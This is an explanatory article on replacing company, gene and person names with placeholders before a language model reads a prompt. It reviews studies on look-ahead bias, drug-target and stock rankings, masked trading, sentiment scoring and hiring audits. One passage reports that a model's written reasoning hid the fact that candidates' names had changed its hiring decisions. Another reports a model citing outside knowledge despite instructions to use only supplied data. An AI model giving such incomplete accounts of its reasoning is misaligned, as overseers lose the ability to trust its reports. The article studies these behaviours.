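# Hiding names from language models: replacing companies, people and other identifiers before the model reads the text

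## What does it mean to hide names from a language model?

Hiding names from a language model means replacing the names in a text with neutral labels before the model reads it. Large language models learn a good deal about well-known companies, people and products from their training text. That information can affect an answer that should be based only on the text or data given to the model.

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, illustrate the problem with a news headline: "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow". The model has to judge whether this is good or bad news for Google's share price. The headline contains nothing about the results, so a reader with no other information would have to answer "neutral".

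A model that has learned about Google may answer differently, and Glasserman and Lin describe two hypothetical ways this could happen. If the training data included Google's poor results for that quarter, the model may answer that the news is bad. They call this error look-ahead bias, because the answer draws on events that came after the headline. If the model has learned nothing about that quarter but a lot about Google's generally good year, it may answer that the news is good. They call this the distraction effect, because general knowledge of the company interferes with the reading of the text. To measure the real effect, they compared trading strategies built on original and altered headlines.

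Replacing company names with "Blahblahblah" turns the headline into "Blahblahblah to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow". The headline still reports the same event, but it no longer contains the word that connected it to the model's information about Google, so "neutral" is the only answer with any support.

Google, in this example, is a named entity, meaning a particular company, person, place, product or other thing that a text refers to by name. Many software tools also count dates and sums of money as named entities. The label that replaces the name is called a placeholder. It can be a word like "Blahblahblah", but is more typically something like FIRM_1 or Gene_088. Researchers often call this replacement anonymisation, though data protection law uses that word more strictly.

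Replacing names affects inference, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the process of generating outputs from a given input. Training comes earlier and produces the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input (the prompt) into an output. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can produce from its parameters alone, without finding it in the prompt. A model "knows" Google's 2019 results only in this sense. Replacing a name doesn't change the parameters, so anyone who can edit a prompt can do it, even with a model they can't retrain. But the model also keeps its knowledge, and other details in the prompt can still lead the model to use it. For example, a headline about the release of a new iPhone points to Apple even if it doesn't name the company.

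Parametric knowledge has a rough end date, the knowledge cutoff, after which the training data contain little or nothing. For GPT-3.5, the model that Glasserman and Lin used, the cutoff was September 2021, well after the autumn of 2019. A model cannot have learned in training what followed a headline published after its cutoff, though it may get that information if the system fetches newer material during inference, for instance through a web search. What the model learned earlier about the company can still affect its answer, so using headlines from after the cutoff protects against look-ahead bias but not against distraction.

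### When is a name a superficial cue?

In the Google example, the name is a superficial cue because it predicts an answer without being a reason for it in the task the model was given. Machine learning has several overlapping terms for this, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) connects them in a formal definition. A task maps input features to a target. Some features are relevant, meaning that they solve the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, and a model that bases its decision on a spurious correlation is taking a shortcut. For the headline, the target is the verdict (good, bad or neutral) and the relevant features are the words that report what happened. "Google" is not one of them, even if the name often appeared with good news in 2019.

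Which features count as spurious depends on what "in the intended way" means. The survey's running example is a program that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label quite well, but it is spurious if the program is supposed to judge by the bird. If the program is supposed to judge by habitat instead, the background becomes relevant and the bird's own features become spurious, even though the photographs and the correlations in them are the same.

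Whether a name distorts an answer or supplies relevant information can likewise depend on the task. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, gave a model a table of 100 genes, with numerical data on their role in colorectal cancer, and asked for the 20 best drug targets. With the gene names visible, the model ranked KRAS first and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", although the table contained nothing about such drugs. Under the label Gene_088, the same gene came fifth. The name distorted the ranking if the task was to rank the genes by the data supplied, but if the task was to decide where a company should put its research money, the existence of working drugs against KRAS is relevant and hiding the name removes that evidence. Cuccarese acknowledges this and does not claim that the ranking without names is better. Some names play both roles in a single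 prompt. The name of a disease, for example, brings in learned associations but also specifies what the analysis is about.

Calling a name spurious is thus a judgement about the task, and researchers make it on different grounds. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead judged a cue by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it would hold up in new data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it would do social or ethical harm. These tests can give different answers for the same name. A company's reputation might still predict its share price in new data, and a human analyst would certainly consider it, but it does not affect what a given headline reports.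 Whether to hide the name therefore depends on whether the model is meant to forecast the price or interpret the headline.

### Two purposes

All of this is meant to keep the model's knowledge out of the answer. People also replace names to keep private data from the model's operator. A hospital that sends patient notes to a commercial model is sending them to another company's computers, and replacing the names limits what that company can learn about the patients.

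The two purposes are easy to confuse because the edited text may look the same, but they concern different names. Parametric knowledge is mainly a problem with famous names. A public headline about Google, for example, contains no secret to protect, but the model has learned a lot about the company in training. An ordinary patient's name was probably not in the training data, so the model has no stored knowledge about the patient, though the name may still suggest a sex or an ethnic background. It needs hiding because its disclosure could do real harm.

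The remedies also differ. A hospital that runs the model on its own machines does not expose the text to an outside operator, but the model's parametric knowledge is the same wherever it runs. The standard of success is stricter for privacy. Keeping knowledge out of an answer only requires that the model does not connect the text with the entity during that one task, while protecting a patient requires that nobody who later obtains the text can identify the patient by comparing it with other records. Users who need the real names back in the output keep a table that links each placeholder to its name, a practice known as pseudonymisation. If the purpose is privacy, they have to guard that table too.

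### Earlier uses of the idea

The principle is much older than language models. In medicine it is called blinding, which *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guide to reporting clinical trials, describes as withholding information about who receives which treatment from people it might influence. According to the guide, Benjamin Franklin is usually credited with its first use. Franklin blindfolded participants so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular 18th-century healing technique, and so exposed it as a sham. A similar test exposed Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face, because he had been picking up cues from facial expressions. Machine learning researchers still call it "Clever Hans behaviour" when a model takes a shortcut.

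Academic journals applied the idea to names. In the 1950s the *American Sociological Review* began to require a detachable cover page so that its editors could conceal who had written a manuscript, according to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent the same paper out for review and varied which author's name reviewers saw, if any. When reviewers saw only a prominent author's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% when they saw only a little-known author's name and 48% when they saw no name. The prominent name therefore helped the paper, and the little-known name hurt it. The experiment doesn't show which verdict the paper deserved, since an author's record may be some guide to the quality of the work.

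Computer scientists adopted the method for programs that read text in the 2010s. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) wanted to test whether a program could answer questions from a document. They collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, all with bullet-point summaries, and made roughly a million fill-in-the-blank questions by removing one entity at a time from the summaries. But a program could answer some of these questions without reading the article. Even a simple statistical model of the newspaper's prose would fill the blank in "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" with "cancer".

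So they replaced every entity with a marker. A story about the BBC and Jeremy Clarkson became a story about ent381 and ent212, and the program had to find the answer in the article. They also shuffled the markers each time the program loaded an item, so that it could not learn associations with any particular marker. They did not recommend the practice for everyday use, because they wrote that a production system would naturally benefit from all the information available, including word statistics.

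Masking the names also caused problems. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, checked 100 of the CNN questions by hand. In eight, the software that worked out which words referred to the same entity had made a critical mistake. Another 17 were ambiguous, or so hard that Chen and colleagues doubted a person could answer them with confidence. They blamed most of these failures on how the data was prepared, including the removal of names. The markers also left at least one superficial cue, the number of times an entity appeared in the article. When Chen and colleagues withheld that count from a simple classifier, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 63.7%.

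In automated fact checking, the motive was to make programs work on unfamiliar material. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, noticed that of 34 statements containing the phrase "American Author", 31 had the same label. A program could score well by picking up that regularity and learn nothing about how evidence bears on a claim. They used delexicalisation, which replaces words with tags for the class they belong to. "Singapore Airlines" became organization-c1 in both the claim and the evidence, so the program could still tell that both passages concerned one company. A model trained on the original text of one dataset scored 83.4% on that dataset but only 48.9% on another. With the numbered tags, the scores were 82.3% on the first dataset and 53.6% on the second. Deleting the names gave 75.3% and 40.2%, both lower than with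 the original text.

In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, an early pre-trained language model, on relation extraction, which means identifying how two entities in a sentence are connected, for example that one founded the other. Given only the two names, BERT scored 0.466 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.683 with the full sentence. When they kept the sentence but replaced each name with its type, such as "person" or "date", it scored 0.686, so on average the model lost nothing. However, it made different mistakes. With the names visible, BERT read a sentence about a woman's birth in Washington state as a statement about where she lived, possibly because "Washington" had appeared in training only with that relation. With types in place of names, it could no longer tell that "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw" were the same boy.

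The scores from these early experiments do not indicate how a current model would perform. The programs were small, and researchers trained them for a single task, often on the masked text itself. A large language model learns its associations in general training, before anyone has chosen a task for it, and most users cannot retrain it. Researchers therefore now replace names in the prompt, as Glasserman and Lin do with headlines. Cuccarese, who takes the term "blinding" from clinical trials, does the same with gene names and stock tickers, and also runs the unaltered prompt in a separate session. Apart from ordinary variation between runs, the difference between the two answers measures what the names contributed.

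## Do the names of companies, stocks and genes change a model's analysis?

A name can trigger a model's parametric knowledge, which the model may mix with the evidence in the prompt or use alone. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked how Gates and Microsoft were related in that context, with "founder" and "visitor" as the options. GPT-3.5 answered "founder", which is true of Gates but not stated in the sentence.

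They explain such mistakes with a causal diagram of three variables: the input text X, the entities E that it names, and the answer Y. Arrows run to Y from both X and E, because the answer depends on the whole sentence and also, separately, on the model's associations with the names. To find the answer that the text supports no matter whom it mentions, one has to remove the separate influence of the names. The standard way to do this in causal statistics is to average over them:

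P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_E P(Y | X, E) P(E)

P(Y | X, E) is the probability of an answer given the text and a particular set of names, and P(E) is how common those names are. The sum averages the answers to the same question about Gates, Jeff Bezos and everyone else who could have walked into the building, giving more weight to common names. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large model, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by changing the names before the model processes them. If the original name never enters the network, no later step can depend on it.

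Hiding a name also hides information the task needs, such as the fact that Bill Gates is a person. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each name with a placeholder and listed three things it might stand for. "Subject_entity" could be Gates, Bezos or Steve Jobs, and "object_entity" could be Google, Microsoft or Meta. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 answered "visitor".

A larger test used sentences whose content contradicted the relation that the model was likely to remember. GPT-3.5 reached an F1 score of 71.8 out of 100 with the lists of possibilities and 37.9 with bare placeholders. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and false answers. Bare placeholders eliminated the remembered answers, but the model often failed to find the right answer. With the lists, remembered answers became more common again when the real names stood in the same position in both, because the model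 could then easily pair Gates with Microsoft. The test does not show how often names mislead a model in ordinary use, because every sentence in it conflicted with the model's memory.

### Rankings of genes and stocks

The question about Gates has a right answer, so a wrong one exposes the influence of the name. A ranking of drug targets or shares usually has no answer key, and a list can look reasonable whatever the model used to produce it. Cuccarese's procedure for comparing rankings with and without names, called epistemic blinding, has six steps:

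1. Find the columns whose entries the model may know unequally well from training, such as gene symbols, stock tickers or drug names.
2. Give each distinct entry a code, such as Gene_001, and use the same code in every dataset, so that the model can still combine what different tables contain about one gene.
3. Look for other details that could reveal an identity, and decide whether to rescale them, group them into ranges or drop them. Market value and sector together, for instance, identify most of the largest companies.
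4. Shuffle the rows and write the prompt, keeping the column headings, units and descriptions.
5. Send the coded prompt and a matching prompt with real names to the same model in separate, fresh sessions, and compare the answers.
6. Translate the codes back into names.

The colorectal cancer ranking was one of four. For each cancer, a scoring formula first ranked about 20,000 human genes and selected the top 100. A language model had written the formula over 13 rounds of revision, working only with numbered features, so gene names did not affect that stage. Anthropic's Claude then picked the top 20. It saw the genes in random order and had to rely on seven figures for each, including how often tumours carry a mutation in the gene and how poorly people tolerate its loss.

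| Cancer | Picks on both lists, out of 20 | Targets of approved drugs found, with codes and with names |
|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 18 | 6 of 6 in both |
| Pancreatic adenocarcinoma | 16 | 1 of 1 in both |
| Chromosomally unstable colorectal cancer | 18 | 1 of 1 in both |
| IDH-wildtype glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 15 | 3 of 3 in both |

On average, the two lists shared 84% of their picks, and both included all 11 candidate genes that an approved drug already targets. The second result is only weak evidence that codes don't make the ranking worse. Eleven genes is a small sample, and the search for a scoring formula had favored formulas that ranked approved targets near the top, so these genes' figures probably made them easy to pick.

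Showing Claude the gene names changed the order of the genes more than it changed which genes were listed. In glioblastoma, PTEN ranked fifteenth under a code and third under its own name, when Claude described it as "the defining PI3K/AKT pathway tumor suppressor". RNF43 rose from twentieth to sixth in pancreatic cancer. Other genes dropped when named. DPP8, which had the strongest combined signal of any gene in the glioblastoma data, fell from third to ninth, and SCN1A fell from second to eleventh in colorectal cancer.

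Cuccarese interprets these shifts as fame bias, in which well-known genes rise and obscure ones with strong data fall. This explanation fits PTEN and DPP8 better than SCN1A, which is well known as an epilepsy gene. Claude may have demoted SCN1A for its link to a different disease, and a human specialist might have done the same.

KRAS, which rose from fifth to first when named, is the clearest case of outside knowledge, but it is less clear that the blinding worked. The justification Claude gave for the coded gene, Gene_088, cites a mutation frequency of 42.1%, and according to Cuccarese's own protocol, a frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS. Another version of that justification, in a table comparing it with the one for the named gene, gives the frequency as 38% and mentions mutations in the "GTPase domain", which is not among the seven features. Unless the table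 paraphrases loosely, Claude may have worked out which gene Gene_088 was, in which case the comparison understates what Claude knew about KRAS.

To see whether the effect extends beyond biology, Cuccarese asked Claude to pick the 20 most attractive value investments from about 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 index. The prompt gave figures on valuation, growth, quality and shareholder returns, which Cuccarese had rescaled to make the companies harder to identify. Two versions of the prompt differed only in whether Claude saw the tickers. Over five runs with different random seeds, seeing the tickers changed about seven of the 20 picks on average, with a range of six to eight.

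These experiments lack a comparison of two runs with the same names. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and Cuccarese ran each cancer only once per condition. Chance alone would explain the average difference between named and coded lists if two named runs typically shared 17 of their 20 genes, whereas the names would explain nearly all of it if the runs shared all 20. The gap between named and coded lists was stable in size across the five stock market runs, but random variation could also produce a stable gap.

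Cuccarese points out that some companies moved consistently. The health insurers Elevance and Cigna rose in four of the five runs when named, and the energy company Coterra fell in three. But if each movement were a coin toss, a given company would rise in at least four of five runs about 19% of the time, and fall in at least three half the time. Each pair of lists contained about 27 different companies, so a few such patterns would be likely by chance. Two health insurers are also not an obvious example of the "brand-recognition bias" that Cuccarese sees in the results.

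Claude's stated reasons are better evidence. They include a fact about RAS inhibitors that was not in the table, which random variation can't explain, so Claude must have used knowledge from training when it wrote the justification. This doesn't show how many places KRAS gained because of that knowledge, or whether other models behave the same way, since Cuccarese tested only Claude.

Cuccarese also suggests that names matter most when the data are ambiguous, because the model then relies more on what it memorized in training. Overlap was 90% for leukaemia, which had a strong signal in the data, and 75% for glioblastoma, which had a weak one. But it was also 90% for colorectal cancer, which had a moderate signal. Ambiguous data would make a ranking less stable even if names had no influence, since small random differences can reorder nearly tied candidates.

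The idea is easier to test when the data do not distinguish the candidates at all. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes an experiment with sets of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. In each set, one brand was real, such as CeraVe, and nine were invented. If the models had ignored the names, they would have recommended the real brand about 10% of the time. Instead, three models recommended it in all 670 valid trials. This need not be an error, because the prompt gave no other reason to choose and a shopper might also prefer a brand that exists. The experiment shows how strongly a name can affect the choice between otherwise identical products, but testing whether a name also outweighs evidence would require products that differ in quality.

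### Trading with masked stocks

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that make a long series of decisions rather than a single ranking. Its benchmark, KTD-FIN, simulates trading in the shares of the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. A model starts with one million yuan and can place orders every trading day, subject to costs and the rules of the Chinese exchanges. It receives only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, with no news, accounts or descriptions of the companies. So if it mentions a company's brand or products, it is drawing on its training or making something up.

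The benchmark has four levels of masking. At the first, which Zhu and colleagues call "bright", the model sees real tickers and dates. "Stock-blind" replaces the tickers with aliases such as asset_0042 but keeps the dates. "Date-blind" keeps the tickers and replaces the dates with day counts such as day_+12. "Blinded" hides both.

Names are harder to hide when the model can look things up, because one unmasked result could identify a stock for the rest of the run. KTD-FIN therefore puts a table of aliases between the model and the data. When the model requests the price history of asset_0042, the software translates the alias into the real ticker, fetches the data and restores the alias before it returns the result. Each stock keeps the same alias throughout a run, so the model can keep track of what it owns, but the aliases change between runs. The software calculates returns and other statistics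 from the original prices, so masking does not distort them.

Zhu and colleagues, several of whom work or have worked at the Chinese company StepFun, tested its model Step-3.5-Flash in most detail. They gave it three kinds of task. In the first, the model received only a list of stock identifiers and the state of its account. In the second, it also received a fixed table of price data for some of the stocks. In the third, it could use six tools to search the market, compare stocks and check risks. They ran these tests over ten periods of about 43 trading days each.

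When given only identifiers, the model bought and sold stocks with real tickers but kept all its money in cash when it saw aliases. With nothing else to prompt the trades, it must have been acting on associations with particular companies. The prompt allowed the model to act if it had a view on an identifier and to place no orders if it had no basis for a decision. Because the prompt contained no evidence about the stocks, the result doesn't show that these associations override evidence.

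The reasons the model gave when it had price data come closer to showing that. Both prompts that supplied data or gave access to it told the model to rely on nothing else. When the model saw real tickers, it still called Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and Yangtze Power a "defensive utility", facts that do not appear in prices. When both tickers and dates were hidden, it cited only measures such as returns, volatility and rank. Removing the identifiers kept outside knowledge out of the explanations, which the instruction alone had not done.

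The two intermediate levels indicate which identifier mattered. With dates hidden but tickers visible, the model still wrote about the "rare-earth sector". With tickers hidden but dates visible, it stopped referring to brands and industries, but it still described one anonymous stock's valuation as "reasonable" and another's "fundamental support" as strong, although it had no data on either. These claims cannot come from knowledge of the company, so a model can go beyond the evidence even when names are hidden.

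The evidence in this part of the study is 14 quoted explanations from one model, with no count of how often each kind occurred. Zhu and colleagues may also have mistaken one detail for a memory. With real names and dates visible, the model mentioned a sharp rise in the chipmaker SMIC's share price on October 18. They argue that it could not have found the date in the data it received, but one of the available tools returned daily price records. The model could have seen the rise there if it was using the tools in that run.

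Masking had less effect on returns than on explanations. The table gives the median return in each condition and includes three other models that Zhu and colleagues tested with tools.

| Model and task | Real tickers and dates | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash, identifiers only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| Step-3.5-Flash, fixed table of data | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Step-3.5-Flash, with tools | −2.11% | −1.83% |
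| GPT-5.5, with tools | −0.15% | −1.43% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0, with tools | −2.97% | −4.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | −0.40% | −1.44% |

For Step-3.5-Flash the differences are small and go in both directions. The other three models each did about one percentage point worse without names. Hiding the names may have kept them from using helpful general knowledge about the companies, or memorized information about how the shares later performed. The medians alone don't show whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

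Masking can also change a model's trading behaviour substantially even when its returns stay similar. Claude Opus 4.7 placed no orders on 20% of trading days with real names, but on only 2% with both tickers and dates hidden, and its annualised turnover rose from 21.4 to 73.5. Masking therefore made Claude trade much more when it had market data, whereas it made Step-3.5-Flash stop trading when it had only identifiers. Counting trades would thus be a poor way to measure how much a model relies on names.

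Returns are an imprecise measure too, because they depend heavily on the market as a whole and on the broad type of stock a portfolio contains. Zhu and colleagues separate these influences with a regression for each trading day:

r_i = f + Σ_k x_ik λ_k + ε_i

The return r of stock i consists of a part f common to all stocks, a part due to its style, and a remainder ε. Style means nine measurable traits, such as recent momentum or volatility. The term x_ik measures how strongly stock i has trait k, and λ_k is how well stocks with that trait did that day. The sum of the remainders in a portfolio, weighted by the size of each holding, measures how much the model gained or lost by picking particular stocks rather than others with similar traits.

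They applied this to ten models that traded from January 2024 to April 2026 with tickers and dates hidden. Five earned more than the index, which rose 36.92%, and the best, Qwen3.6-Plus, gained 85.29%. Yet picking individual stocks reduced returns for nine of the ten, with contributions ranging from +0.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 to −77.8 for Kimi-K2.6. A model could therefore switch from famous companies to unfamiliar ones of the same style and earn much the same return, so the small differences in the table do not show that names had no effect on its choices. The comparison cannot measure the effect of names directly, because it has no version with real tickers.

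All the masked results depend on the mask working. To test it, Zhu and colleagues showed ten models the masked data for 200 combinations of stock and date, and asked them to identify both. The best two models named the right stock on their first guess in 3.0% of cases, against 0.3% by chance. The right stock was among a model's first five guesses in up to 10.2% of cases, against 1.4% by chance. One model, GLM-5.1, placed the date within seven trading days in 16.0% of cases, against 1.9% by chance. No model got both the stock within five guesses and the date within seven trading days in more than 1.5% of cases.

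Zhu and colleagues conclude that the remaining leakage is negligible. It is small in absolute terms, but the best models still identified stocks about ten times as often as chance. Each of these models also saw data for only one date. A trading model follows the same aliases for weeks or, in the ten-model comparison, for more than two years, so it has more data from which to recognise a company. However, trading models are not asked to identify their stocks and may never try. The probe supports the claim that masking removed most of the connection between the data and real companies, but it does not show that masking removed all of it.

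### Company names in sentiment scores and investment advice

Rating the tone of a financial text is simpler than trading and allows a more direct comparison. In *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) asked seven models to rate passages from Japanese companies' earnings reports for 2019 to 2023. The models rated each passage from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the instructions and once without. The company-specific bias is the first score minus the second, so a positive number means naming the company raised the rating.

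For GPT-4o, the name changed about 18% of roughly 10,000 ratings, raising 13% and lowering 5%. For Claude 3 Haiku, it raised 3% and lowered 16%. GPT-3.5 was the least stable, with about a third of its ratings changed, roughly half up and half down. Nearly all the changes in these three models were by one point. The small Qwen2-7B changed only 3% of its ratings, but it gave usable pairs for fewer than 2,000 passages, so that figure is weak evidence about the other passages.

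The more capable of these now-old models generally changed fewer ratings, though even Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 13%. As with Cuccarese's rankings, some of the changes may be noise, because Nakagawa and colleagues do not report how much a rating varies when a model receives the same prompt twice. Random variation would not easily explain why GPT-4o's changes were mostly upward and Claude 3 Haiku's mostly downward, but adding any name at all might shift a model's ratings, whatever it knows about the particular company. The true effect could also be larger than the measured one if the models received unedited passages like the sample that Nakagawa and colleagues print. That sample contains the words "The Nissan Group", so the version without a name would still have identified the company.

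Fame did not help in any uniform way. According to their figures, the companies that gained from being named were on average larger than those that lost when the model was GPT-4o, but smaller when it was GPT-3.5. (Nakagawa and colleagues describe the GPT-3.5 result as a bias against smaller companies, which is the reverse of what the averages indicate.)

They also checked whether the shifts predicted share prices. With GPT-3.5, companies whose ratings rose when named did 1.40 percentage points better over the next 60 trading days than companies whose ratings fell, after adjusting for general market factors. Claude 3 Haiku showed a similar but less certain pattern, and the other models showed no significant difference at 60 days. Where the shifts predicted prices, they might reflect real knowledge of the company or look-ahead bias, since the reports were several months to several years old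 when the models rated them.

In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how six models give investment advice when the evidence conflicts. They gave each model equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling a named stock. Each argument for buying predicted a 5% rise and each argument for selling a 5% fall, so the prompt gave no reason to prefer either decision. They did this for 427 S&P 500 companies and asked about each one ten times, with the arguments in random order. A stock's preference score is the absolute difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" decisions, divided by ten. A score of 1 means the model made the same decision every time. Deciding by coin toss would give an average score of about 0.25, because ten tosses rarely split evenly.

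All six models scored above that level on average. Llama 4 Scout was the most consistent, with averages from 0.75 for makers of everyday consumer goods to 0.96 for energy companies, while GPT-4.1's averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.48. Company size affected some models' scores. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.43 and 0.40, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that models form firmer opinions about large companies because the training data contain more about them.

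The scores do not isolate the effect of the name, though. Because the scores have no sign, a high score for large companies could mean that the model always bought them or always sold them. A model that tends to buy everything would also score close to 1 for every company, whether or not it recognised any of them.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, used the same balanced prompts but kept the sign, and found such general tendencies. Of the five models they tested, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Scout leaned most strongly towards buying. Adjusting a single neuron in each model balanced the overall numbers of "buy" and "sell" decisions, changing 29.6% of Qwen's decisions and 32.5% of Llama's. The adjustment was the same for every company, so at least part of Llama's high preference score in the earlier study is probably a general inclination to buy, which hiding company names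 would not necessarily remove.

Differences between models can also come from gaps in what they know. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) compared the American ChatGPT with the Chinese DeepSeek on Chinese companies. ChatGPT was more optimistic, and its numerical forecasts were significantly less accurate. The bias was weaker for companies whose shares also trade on a foreign exchange, and it disappeared when Cao and colleagues added Chinese news to the prompt. Hiding the company names would have stopped ChatGPT from drawing on its incomplete knowledge without supplying the missing information.

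Replacing names doesn't help when the user wants the model to supply them. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described investors' budgets, time horizons and attitudes to risk to seven models, without naming any companies, and asked what to buy. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model recommends every product equally often and approaches 1 when a few products receive nearly all the recommendations. For the amounts invested in stocks, the index averaged 0.95, with Apple and Microsoft among the consistent favourites.

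## Do the names of people, authors and speakers change a model's judgement?

Even without other information about a job applicant, a model may infer their sex, ethnic background or nationality from their name and apply what it has learned about that group to them. It may also judge the same text or answer differently depending on the author or source it is labelled with.

### Names on job applications

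Long before language models existed, economists tested whether names affect employers' decisions by sending out fictitious applications that differed in little but the name and counting the replies. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that applications with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A 2022 experiment with about 83,000 applications to large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

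In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the 2022 design to 14 language models. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real job postings, and each model judged 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

GPT-3.5, released in 2023, chose candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

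Random variation, which weakened several of the company comparisons, is less of a problem here. Only pairs in which the model accepted one candidate and rejected the other contribute to the gap, and random changes would favour each side about equally often. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5, the White name won 953 of these pairs and the Black name won 443. The test statistic is about 186, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The effect is real but small, since both candidates received the same decision in 94% of pairs. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods first reversed the bias and then reduced it. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare training methods directly.

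The results of other audits vary. *Can AI Judge You?*, a 2026 paper on hiring systems, cites a large 2025 experiment in which several models gave higher scores to female names but lower scores to Black male names. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), White male names scored lowest wherever a significant difference remained, but the paper warns that a replication could well overturn this result.

The rest of the prompt can also determine whether a name matters. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started from simple tests where an instruction not to discriminate had brought the gaps close to zero. They kept the instruction and added realistic details: an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta as the employer, gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in favour of Black candidates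 appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11.

The experiment doesn't show the effect of the employer's name alone, because the name appeared alongside the other details. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but gaps of similar size remained after they removed it. The gap disappeared when they asked the commercial models to reason before answering, but it returned when they added a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

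In the hiring tests, the models' written reasoning did not reveal that names had changed their decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. When Claude ranked drug targets, by contrast, it openly cited a fact that was not in the data.

Part of the disagreement between audits comes from their design. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). The choice between rating and ranking applicants made about as much difference as the applicants'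 apparent group.

One of their side experiments shows how easily a false gap can arise. In the main hiring test, every application appeared under every type of name, and Black and White names both received an average rating of 3.18. In the side experiment, which was smaller and lacked that balance, Black names averaged 2.96 and White names 3.39, presumably because the White names happened to be on stronger applications.

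### What remains when the name is gone

In a name-swap test, hiding the names makes the two applications identical, so the gap has to disappear. But real applicants differ in many other details, some of which also indicate their group. Leaving out the name, race and sex in the hope of equal treatment is called fairness through unawareness. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) defines it as making predictions without explicitly using protected attributes, and notes that this is not enough to prevent discrimination.

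Let A be the applicant's group and X everything left in the application after the name is removed. The model's decision is a function f(X), so it never uses A directly. But if P(A | X) differs from P(A), the rest of the application gives information about the applicant's group, and f can still treat the groups differently.

Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Their example is a Facebook user who deletes the fields for sex and for "interested in". Months of online activity would almost certainly still reveal the user's sexual orientation. In redlining, an older case, lenders who refused loans in certain neighbourhoods could exclude Black applicants without asking about race.

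Karvonen and Marks tested one such clue by adding a line about membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, to signal White ones. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

A college can also suggest prestige or a type of education, so this gap might have had little to do with race. To find out, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal calculations. A model represents each piece of text as a vector v, a long list of numbers. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they found the direction u in which the vectors for Black and White candidates differed on average. They then changed every vector as follows:

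v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

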